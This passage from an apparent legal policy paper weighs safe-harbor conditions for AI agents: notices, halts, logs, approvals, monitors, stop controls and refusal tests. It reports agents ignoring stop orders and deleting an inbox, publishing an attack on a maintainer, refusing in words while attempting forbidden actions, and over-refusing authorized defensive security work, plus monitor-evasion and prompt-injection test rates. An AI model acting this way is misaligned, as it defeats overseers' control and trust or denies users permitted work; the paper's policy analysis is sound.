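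Chocron and colleagues tested a way to trace agents that have no IDs. An authorized body plants a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the model's provider to search its logs from around that time for the marker. In their tests, the search found every code that reached the model. An operator who wants to hide can strip out such codes, so the researchers also planted combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic.

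With five features planted and three needed for a match, the search identified 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. An operator who knew the list of possible features and rewrote every message cut the success rate to 19.2%. The conversations were synthetic, so real ones may give different results.

Even the 1.5% error rate is a problem at scale. If 10,000 innocent conversations were active during the period searched, the provider would match about 150 of them along with the right one. A stricter setting, with nine features planted and six needed for a match, would reduce the false matches to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. A match can justify a closer look at an account but not suspending it. Chocron and colleagues also want providers to review matches before acting and to accept requests only from authorized bodies, so the shop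 owner would need the police or a platform's abuse team to make the request for her.

### What the recipient must do

A host only has to remove material, but an agent's company may have to choose among four responses.

| Response | When it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the task | The harm is continuing | An abrupt stop can leave work half finished |
| Revoke credentials | The agent keeps entering an account or system | Sub-agents may hold credentials of their own |
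| Reverse the action | The agent made a payment, an order or a change to data | Others may have relied on it, and some acts are final |
| Fix the fault | The same error keeps harming different people | The error may return in another form |

The obvious response to the shop owner's complaint is to halt the agent's task, but the company that receives the complaint may not control the task. Perez notes that stopping the activity at one point can leave it running elsewhere. For instance, if the agent wrote a small program to check prices, that program could keep sending requests after the model's provider cut off the model. A recipient that can't stop the harm should therefore have to forward the notice promptly to the company that can, and tell the complainant it has done so.

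Halting an agent can also be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. That left no running engine to supply the train's air brakes, and the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records between systems could leave some of them in neither one. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". A notice rule could similarly let a company finish or undo the agent's current step before stopping it, if the company records why.

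The company can often avoid a full halt. Blycha and colleagues discuss narrowing an agent's authority instead of revoking it, and also revocation that extends to sub-agents. In the shop's case, the operator could bar the agent from that one website and let it keep checking others.

Chan and colleagues use the term rollback infrastructure for tools that void or undo an agent's actions. Such tools exist in some areas, but there is no general one. Banks void fraudulent payments, social media companies take down posts, and researchers have built software that returns an agent's environment to an earlier saved state. Merchants may resist a general tool because they can't plan around orders that might disappear. Easy reversal could also make users and developers less careful, which Chan and colleagues suggest handling through insurance premiums and deductibles. A safe harbor can require an agent's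 company to undo what it controls and to request the rest, but it can't sensibly require those requests to succeed, because a bank or merchant may refuse.

Developers have the main duty to fix faults because they can change the product for everyone. Perez describes a 2023 recall of about two million Teslas in which the company added driver alerts and restrictions through a software update, without taking any cars off the road. If several unrelated businesses complained that the same agent ignored request limits, its developer could likewise send an update to fix it.

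### Deadlines, errors and appeals

An agent can do a great deal of damage in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act gives websites to respond, but its company also has more to investigate than a website does. A draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, proposes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) with several deadlines instead of one. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member whose agent entered another organization's system without permission would notify that organization as soon as possible. The member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days.

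SAFE covers incidents that companies report themselves, but it gives them no formal legal protection for reporting. A statute could offer that protection and also cover complaints from outsiders, who see many harms that a deployer can't.

Choosing the deadline is hard, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies receive 1,000 notices a month and have 72 hours to review each one. Of these, 300 are unfounded, close to the share of copyright requests that Urban and colleagues judged questionable. If reviewers fail to spot 20% of the unfounded notices and wrongly reject 5% of the 700 valid ones, they halt 60 agents that did nothing wrong and leave 35 harmful ones running.

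Suppose the legislature shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Hurried reviewers might wrongly accept twice as many unfounded notices and wrongly reject twice as many valid ones. But if the law punishes a company only for leaving a harmful agent running, the company may halt the agent whenever it is in doubt. It might then accept 60% of the unfounded notices and reject only 1% of the valid ones.

The last column of the table adds up how long harmful agents run after a notice arrives. It assumes that reviewers use all the time allowed and that an agent runs for 30 days if they wrongly reject the notice against it.

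| Deadline and behavior | Harmless agents halted | Harmful agents left running | Total hours of harmful running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 60 | 35 | 73,080 |
| 24 hours, twice the mistakes | 120 | 70 | 65,520 |
| 24 hours, halting when in doubt | 180 | 7 | 21,672 |

In the second row, the shorter deadline reduces harmful running time by only about 10%, because the extra agents left running cancel most of the gain from faster decisions. In the third row, the reduction is about 70%, but three times as many innocent users lose their agents. The result a legislature gets depends as much on the penalties for each kind of mistake as on the length of the deadline.

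Splitting the decision in two would avoid some of this conflict. The company would block only the disputed action, such as visits to the shop's website, within a few hours, and then have 72 hours to decide on any broader restriction. Each of the 300 unfounded notices would cause a brief, narrow restriction, and reviewers would lift 240 of these restrictions. This works only where the company can isolate the disputed action. If an agent is spending a customer's money on the wrong things, the company may need to stop it entirely.

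Users need a quick appeal as well. The wait of 10 to 14 business days under copyright law could ruin a business that takes customer orders through its agent. The company should tell the user at once what it stopped and why, pass on enough of the complaint for the user to answer it, and decide an appeal within a day or two. It shouldn't have to give the user's name and address to the complainant, since an intermediary can hold them.

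An appeal should succeed if the complaint was wrong or if the user has fixed the problem. Copyright law lacks the second ground, since a pirated film can't be repaired, but it is normal in aviation. After US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, rather than setting a date for its return. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven, and none fully explained when a system may restart. Private rules can be just as vague. Agoragentic, a marketplace for agents, accepts counter-notices but doesn't promise to restore anything by a set time.

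False complaints will be a problem even if they carry a penalty. It is an offense to activate a British train's emergency alarm without reasonable cause, yet one operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018. Software can write complaints far faster than people can set off alarms, and Chan and colleagues expect agents to become able to write convincing ones. They suggest that identity binding for people who file reports could reduce fakes. A company should also be able to stop giving priority to senders whose complaints repeatedly prove unfounded, as European platforms can.

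### Harm that a notice comes too late to prevent

A notice arrives after an agent has acted, so it is most useful when the harm is ongoing or repeated, as when an agent floods a website, sends a stream of harassing messages or reorders the same goods every week. Stopping the agent then prevents most of the harm still to come. But a notice comes too late to prevent a wire transfer to a criminal or the deletion of the only copy of a file. If a safe harbor required only a good response to complaints, it would protect the company in these cases too, even though the procedure would not help the victims.

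Complaints can still protect other users. The egg purchase happened to Fowler once, but the same failure to get approval could have cost many other users money. A company that counts such complaints together can find the fault after a few of them rather than hundreds.

Perez's study suggests that harmful AI systems often keep running. He had two language models from rival companies independently classify publicly reported AI incidents, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing had stopped the system. The figure doesn't show how many of those harms were ongoing ones that a notice could have ended, and few of the incidents involved agents. Where an agentic system could in principle have been stopped, the missing element was mostly a technical way to stop it, not a legal one, so a right to complain wouldn't have helped much.

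### Deciding who the repeat offender is

Under copyright's repeat-infringer rule, service providers close the accounts of users who repeatedly infringe. When an AI agent repeatedly causes harm, the cause may be the user, but it may also be the deployer, the model or the agent's configuration (its instructions, tools and permissions).

| Unit | When it fits | How people evade it | Whom it over-punishes |
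|---|---|---|---|
| User account | A user keeps directing fraud | Opening new accounts | Colleagues who share the account; users whose agent a malicious website redirected |
| Agent configuration | One setup keeps failing | Changing a line and calling it new | Careful users of the same template |
| Deployer | A business ignores complaints | Forming a new company | Customers of its other, harmless agents |
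| Model version | Unrelated deployers report the same fault | Releasing a nearly identical version | Everyone who relies on the model |

A repeat-offender rule that suspended whole model versions would cut off harmless users, as an export-control order did in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring access on July 1, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

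Punishing the agent achieves little. Kolt notes that agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or confinement could deter them. Shutting down a bad configuration is better understood as a repair than as a punishment. Any sanction meant to change behavior must reach a person or company, which is another reason to require identity binding.

The most defensible rule applies first to the smallest unit that explains the incidents, such as a single agent, and moves to a larger one if they continue. If one retailer's price-checking agent floods several shops with requests, its configuration has to change. If the retailer's other agents then do the same, the retailer becomes the repeat offender, and if unrelated retailers' agents cause the same problem, the developer has to act. Agoragentic's policy would allow this, since the marketplace can restrict accounts, agents,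 providers or listings. But under the policy Agoragentic only "may" do so, and Cox's record shows that a discretionary policy can mean very little. A statute should require the company to record which unit it chose and why.

A repeat-offender rule should count confirmed incidents, not raw notices, and weigh them against the number of tasks performed. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to consider abuses as a share of a person's activity.

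Copyright scholars have considered cutting off repeat offenders' access to generative models. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* predicts that if courts recreated notice-and-takedown for generative AI, they would likely require companies to stop repeat infringers from generating content. In a law journal note, Anderson would make such cutoffs one factor in deciding whether a developer is liable for neglecting reasonable alternatives in its design or processes. Other factors would include filters and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses).

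Anderson's test would catch a company that closed accounts but left an obvious flaw in its model. However, he acknowledges that it would be hard to establish which precautions were available at the time, because the industry is fast-moving and secretive. Courts are also less likely to create such a rule in copyright after the Supreme Court's Cox ruling, so a legislature that wants one for agents will have to write it.

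### Agents that no provider can switch off

All of this assumes that some company can reach the agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it without an account that a provider could close. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method still works if a commercial service hosts the model, because the service keeps logs, but it doesn't cover models that operators run on their own equipment. Chan and colleagues observe that no intermediary can monitor agents run this way, so reports from the people and systems that deal with them are especially valuable.

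The victim's best option may then be to complain to a service the agent depends on, such as its payment company, email provider or cloud host. Perez proposes emergency authority to order interruption at this level of infrastructure. But each service can cut off only what it provides, and a determined operator can switch providers. Websites have long had this problem. When eBay blocked a crawler's internet addresses and the crawling continued, eBay had to get a court injunction.

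Open weights also make it harder to decide who can qualify for protection. A business that runs an open-weight agent on its own servers can meet the same conditions as any other deployer, because it can halt the agent just as easily. The model's developer can publish a corrected version and warn users, but it can't make anyone install it. Anderson describes a similar imbalance in copyright, where developers with no continuing relationship with their users may have a defense that isn't available to developers who keep supervising and updating their models.

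A safe harbor shouldn't add to that imbalance by excusing open-weight developers from the duty to halt while giving them the same protection as companies that accept it. If the person running the agent couldn't be identified, the victim would have no one who could stop it and, because the developer was protected, no one to sue.

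## Choosing logging and oversight requirements

Complaints come too late to prevent some harms, so a safe harbor also needs conditions that apply before an agent acts. The obvious candidates are action logs, which record an agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and results, and controls that let people or software limit, check or stop the agent.

A drafter can judge each candidate requirement by whether it reduces harm, whether an outsider can check that the company follows it, what it costs, and whether a small firm can manage it. A requirement often meets some of these criteria but not others. An approval prompt costs almost nothing and is easy to check, but recent studies suggest that people approve nearly everything. A log prevents little harm on its own, since it only records what has already happened, but without one nobody can check the other practices.

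### What an action log should record

Someone investigating Fowler's egg purchase would want to know what he asked for, how much the agent could spend, whether the software triggered its approval step and what the agent sent to the grocery site. *Acting with AI* proposes that companies keep records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state, and of any checks that the agent was still doing what the user wanted.

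*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a more detailed design from JFrog, a software company. Each session has a log with an identifier, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a time-stamped list of events. A second, signed record links the sessions to their result, such as a change to a program or a closed customer-service case, and names the person accountable for it.

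That link helps because a victim has to work backward from the result. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. *Acting with AI* says the evidence in such a case is likely to be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, comments and blog drafts.

A liability rule would need some changes to JFrog's design. Kainan and Hershman make recording the model's identity optional, but a statute should require it, because the same fault may appear at several businesses that use the same version of a model. Their log also includes the model's written reasoning, which can help an investigator. Courts shouldn't treat that reasoning as a reliable account of why the agent acted, since it can leave out what determined the action. The statute should also require companies to log refused approvals,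 blocked payments and every use of the stop control, so that outsiders can check whether the controls work.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers (roughly, the developers) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty and also requires them to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Kainan and Hershman note that none of these articles defines a format for recording an agent's session.

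These articles don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish compliance standards (Data Protection Report, 2026), so an American drafter has no finished European log format to copy. A shopping agent like Fowler's would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

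### Tamper evidence, retention and privacy

A log is weak evidence if the company can rewrite it after an accident. The usual protection is a digest, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Kainan and Hershman's signed record contains the digest of every log it cites, so a later edit would be obvious.

A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting a log. One proposal is therefore to keep the logs and the signing key where the agent can't reach them, and to treat a missing record as a failed check. A statute could also require companies to number their log entries and send digests of them to an outside party every day. The outside party would learn nothing about the users, but it could see a gap if an entry were deleted.

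Six months is too short a retention period for American lawsuits, since many states give an injured person two or three years to sue. But keeping everything for three years would create a large store of private information. If an agent manages someone's email, its log can include messages from friends, doctors and employers who never agreed to have them kept. The log is also a target for thieves, because it can contain account details and business secrets.

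Splitting the log would reduce this conflict. For as long as people can sue, the company could keep a basic record of what the agent did, when, under which permissions, and who approved it. It would delete the full messages and web pages after six months, unless somebody had complained or the company knew of an incident. Kainan and Hershman note that the signed record survives if a company has to delete a log to protect personal data. That record would prove that the log existed and which tools the agent used, but it couldn't restore the deleted messages.

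Text logs are cheap to store, but screenshots cost much more. Suppose a firm's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and each task produces half a megabyte of text. Six months of logs would take up about 900 gigabytes and cost about $18 a month to store, at two cents per gigabyte per month. If the firm also saved 50 megabytes of screenshots for every task, the bill would be about $1,800 a month. A small firm could afford to store the text but might not be able to afford the screenshots, so the rule shouldn't require firms to save them routinely. Securing the logs and answering requests for them would probably cost more than storing them.

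Users should be able to see what their own agents did. An outsider injured by an agent needs only the part of the log that concerns her, and a court can decide whether she should get more. Auditors need log samples and test results, but usually don't need names. The statute should bar companies from using logs they keep for the safe harbor to train models or target advertising, since otherwise the safe harbor would give them a reason to collect more data.

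### When a log is missing

Plaintiffs can use a company's records against it, as Cox found, so companies have a reason to record little. Ordinary evidence law only partly counters this incentive. In federal court, a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable (an "adverse inference"), but only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. These rules don't help a victim if the company never made a log.

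*Acting with AI* would close that gap. It argues that missing or selectively designed logs should count as evidence of a defective design, and that they can justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging, because the company most likely to face liability usually also controls the main evidence. Nobody has yet tested this proposal against how courts decide cases. Under the AI Act, regulators can fine companies for the same failure, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. A fine doesn't depend on anyone suing, but unlike the presumptions in the EU's Product Liability Directive, it doesn't help a victim prove anything.

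An adverse inference, in which courts presume that missing logs would have helped the victim, can give a company a reason to keep logs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company is at fault in half of its incidents. With full logs, victims win 90% of the cases in which it was at fault and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. Without logs, victims can prove much less and win only 25%, so the company is better off recording nothing. If an adverse inference raises that 25% to 70%, the company is better off keeping logs.

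But suppose the company reads the log after an incident and sees that it was at fault. It faces a 90% chance of losing with the log and 70% without it, so it still gains by destroying that log. An adverse inference can therefore give companies a reason to keep logs in general without stopping them from destroying the most damaging ones. Preventing that destruction requires a heavier penalty for deliberate deletion and digests held by an outsider, which show when a log is missing.

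When a record is missing, a court should draw inferences only about what that record would have settled. If a company has no record of an approval, the court can presume that the user never gave one, but it shouldn't presume that the agent ignored its spending limit. A brief outage that lost unrelated records shouldn't matter. The consequences of a missing record should fall on whoever controls the logging, as *Acting with AI* proposes. A plumber who uses a booking agent on someone else's platform can switch on the platform's log but can't build one, so the plumber should be responsible only for failing to switch it on.

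### How carefully people approve

Requiring a person's approval is the most natural form of oversight, and it fits the egg purchase exactly. *Acting with AI* would require approval before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. But a company can't make people read the requests they are asked to approve.

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed the user's permission by default to run many commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command.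 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the real catch rate may be higher. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these approval requests with an automated check, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Even so, the measured rate is so low that the real one could be much higher and approval still wouldn't look like a strong safeguard.

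Many people stop looking at approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

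*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide whether to let an agent act, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A court should therefore hesitate to treat a long history of approvals as proof that the user was happy with what the agent did.

Consumers may supervise agents better when they get fewer and clearer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For the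 second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person for approval. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
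| Model screens, person decides the rest | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets category rules first | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Category rules did surprisingly badly, finishing worst, because people mostly didn't use them to decide calmly in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to make hurried decisions later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

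Some of these approvals were sensible. Everyone in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and most people would welcome that call even though it wasn't part of the task. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group without random assignment, and the rules group's disadvantage compared with the screening group was no longer statistically significant after a correction. The safest conclusion is that offering people category rules doesn't protect them unless they choose firm ones.

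The 60% in Yan's first group is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants read 18 plain descriptions, while many of Anthropic's testers saw dozens of requests during technical work. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the wording or number of requests mattered, but both support making requests rare and clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

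Another option is to have users approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, although they may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they spot a danger.

A reviewer can also miss a problem despite reading every request carefully, because harm can come from a sequence of harmless-looking steps (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*). An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to send email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could leak data. By the time the agent asks for approval, it may already have broken a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen meant to help by linking the request to earlier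 steps and showing their combined effect.

A safe harbor should require user approval for a short list of actions: payments above a set amount, binding agreements, permanent deletion and public statements about a named person. It shouldn't give companies credit for every approval they collect, because they would ask more often and accumulate consents while people paid less attention to each request. The request should state the amount, the recipient and whether the action can be undone. If it doesn't, the approval shouldn't count against the user in court. *Acting with AI* similarly argues that a user's informed and specific choice to switch an agent to autonomous mode can increase the user's share of the fault, but shouldn't excuse the company for everything the agent then does.

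Businesses whose staff approve an agent's actions could also test how well the staff catch bad requests. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice, and a hospital could occasionally add a fake request that staff should reject to the real ones. An outsider could then check what share of the fake requests staff caught. Such tests would be harder to justify with consumers, who haven't agreed to them and may find them annoying.

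### Limits, monitoring and stop controls

Limits that software enforces don't depend on anyone's attention. If a payment account blocks any purchase over $200 without new approval, the limit works as well on the hundredth purchase as on the first. An outsider can test the limit by trying to spend $201, and a small firm can usually get this kind of limit from a payment company.

A payment limit wouldn't have saved Fowler, though, because few people would set one below $31.43. It might not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, the user in the Davos case, either. While he slept, his agent promised in a message to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), but it made no payment that a limit could have blocked. He told the organizers that he couldn't pay, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A company that relies on payment limits also has to restrict what its agent can agree to.

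Blocking a whole category of action is harder than blocking a payment, because software has to recognize which tools belong to the category. Yan built a system that used a language model to classify tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules on 120 tools, many chosen for being ambiguous or high-stakes, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this to 11% but caused more unnecessary requests. Withholding the password or permission from the agent is more reliable, where the job allows it.

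Automated monitoring is more flexible than a fixed limit. In Anthropic's study, the software check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This second comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

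Outside testers also tried to defeat the check. It missed 12% of attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded with the check on. But the success rate was only 0.09% with the check off, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to hijacking.

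These are good results for one company's product in the summer of 2026, but they don't show that a cheaper check from another company would do as well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The response to an alarm also matters. In Yan's study, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for approval, along with three that the task required. People approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped the three required ones.

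*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A rule that requires one specific monitoring method can therefore go out of date. A statute can instead require companies that rely on monitoring to test it against recent incidents whenever they change the model, and to keep the results.

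A stop control is the last resort, and it has to work from outside the model, because an instruction typed into the conversation is just more text for the model to process. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. A stop control should cut off the agent's tools and passwords, including those of any sub-agents, after bringing the current step to a safe point. An outsider can test it in minutes by starting a harmless task and triggering the stop. It reduces harm only if someone is watching or a complaint arrives in time, but it costs little.

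Many agents had documented controls of this kind at the end of 2025, but some didn't. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues also recorded how users could supervise and stop the 30 agents:

- Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop option even though they ran autonomously, and some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once.
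- Five gave users no easy way to step in while a task was running.
- Ten showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, and another six showed only a summary of its reasoning.
- Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.
- Nine documented a sandbox or similar isolation, which confines the agent to an environment where its mistakes do less damage.

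Approval steps varied by type of product. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments. Because the Index relies on documentation, it may have missed undocumented controls. A safe harbor could easily remove that doubt by requiring companies to publish which controls they have.

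Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and many businesses build their agents on a larger company's platform. A small deployer can therefore get logs, limits and a stop button from its supplier, if the supplier offers them. But platforms often leave customers to set up safeguards themselves. HubSpot's agent builder, for instance, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The safe harbor should let a small deployer rely only on those supplier controls it has switched on.

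### Which practices to require

The table applies the four questions to each practice. "High-risk uses" means work where a mistake could seriously affect someone's health, livelihood, legal rights or essential services. The AI Act's list is a reasonable starting point, though a US drafter may want to add agents that control large sums of money.

| Practice | Judgment | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic log of instructions, model version, permissions, actions, approvals and blocks | Require now | Text is cheap to store, and an auditor can run a test task and compare it with the log |
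| Log digests held by an outsider | Require now | They expose edits and deletions without revealing users' data, and a small firm can automate them |
| Enforced spending limits and restricted permissions | Require now | They work without anyone's attention and are easy to test, though they miss small losses and promises |
| Stop control outside the model | Require now | It limits continuing harm, and an outsider can test it in minutes |
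| Approval for a short list of serious actions, in plain language | Require now | People miss a lot, but a rare and clear request costs little, and the log shows whether it appeared |
| Full messages and web pages kept for years | High-risk uses only | They help investigators but endanger privacy and cost more to secure |
| Trained staff who watch the agent and can stop it | High-risk uses only | Staff are expensive, and planted test requests can show whether they pay attention |
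| Automated monitoring that can block actions | High-risk uses only | It beat human review in Anthropic's tests, but quality may vary and small firms depend on suppliers |
| A minimum catch rate for monitoring | Not yet checkable | The rate depends on the test cases, and no common set exists that would stay valid as models change |
| "Meaningful" review by consumers | Not yet checkable | A log can record a click and how long it took, but not whether the person understood the request |
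| Written reasoning that fully explains the agent's actions | Not yet checkable | Nobody can reliably confirm that the reasoning is complete |

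## Choosing refusal requirements

Approval steps can protect users from their agents' mistakes, but they don't protect anyone from a user who wants to do harm. Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network will approve every step. A safe harbor therefore needs to require agents to refuse harmful or unlawful tasks like this one.

### Three different duties

A legislature could require a company to have a refusal policy, to show that its agent reaches a set refusal rate on a test, or to make its agent refuse certain kinds of acts. Meeting each requirement proves something different, and a company can meet any of them without making its agent safer.

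| Duty | What compliance proves | How to comply without a safer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Have a refusal policy | The company decided what its agent should refuse | Publish the policy and leave the agent unchanged |
| Reach a refusal rate | The agent refused that share of the test's requests on that date | Train it on the test, or make it refuse anything similar |
| Refuse listed acts | The agent declined those acts in the cases someone examined | Count a written refusal even if the agent or a sub-agent does the task anyway |

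A written policy costs little and gives the public a promise to hold the company to, but a company can fail to follow it, as Cox did with its detailed policy. A list of acts the agent must refuse comes closest to what the public wants, but no agent refuses perfectly. If one failure broke the condition, hardly any company could rely on the safe harbor. If the law required only "reasonable" efforts, the parties would again argue about what was reasonable. The list therefore needs a test of whether the agent refuses reliably enough, and the details of that test matter a good deal.

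### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most safety tests measure what a model writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) also recorded what six models did. They gave each model simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked it to do things it shouldn't, such as pulling confidential patient records. Some requests included a manipulative story. For each of three sets of standing instructions, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action.

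| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to check authorization first | Told to use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

When told to use tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but in 211 of them it also attempted the forbidden action. Even when told to check authorization, the six models both refused in words and attempted the action a combined 219 times. If a test covered only the replies, a company could score well even though its agent copied the records.

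Claude's lead is also smaller than it looks. Under ordinary instructions, it used no tools in 74% of runs, so it couldn't do anything forbidden in those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column is also due to making fewer tool calls of every kind.

A refusal test has to score a model's words as well as its actions, because a test that counts only actions misses harmful answers given without them. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web page that the model could open. The models opened the page for between 7.8% and 89.9% of the requests, depending on the model. Mistral-7B opened it least often, but it often answered from memory instead, and it gave a harmful response to 67.2%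 of the requests overall.

The software around a model also affects whether an agent refuses harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in its basic setup. When given an explicit safety check and the option to refuse, they refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. A model developer's test results therefore may not apply to every agent that other companies build on the model. The test should cover the finished agent, with the tools and instructions its users will get.

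### Refusing lawful work

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it also refuses lawful users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an authorized competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those to secure a system against attack.

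The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't, possibly because attackers often claim permission falsely. Mythos 5.1, a newer model, errs somewhat in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it can't verify. A typed claim is weak evidence either way, so a safe harbor should let companies rely on permission they have checked outside the conversation. Anthropic already does something similar by giving only vetted users access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity.

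Those limits also affect unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), cites Anthropic's figures showing that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on a coding test with no cybersecurity tasks.

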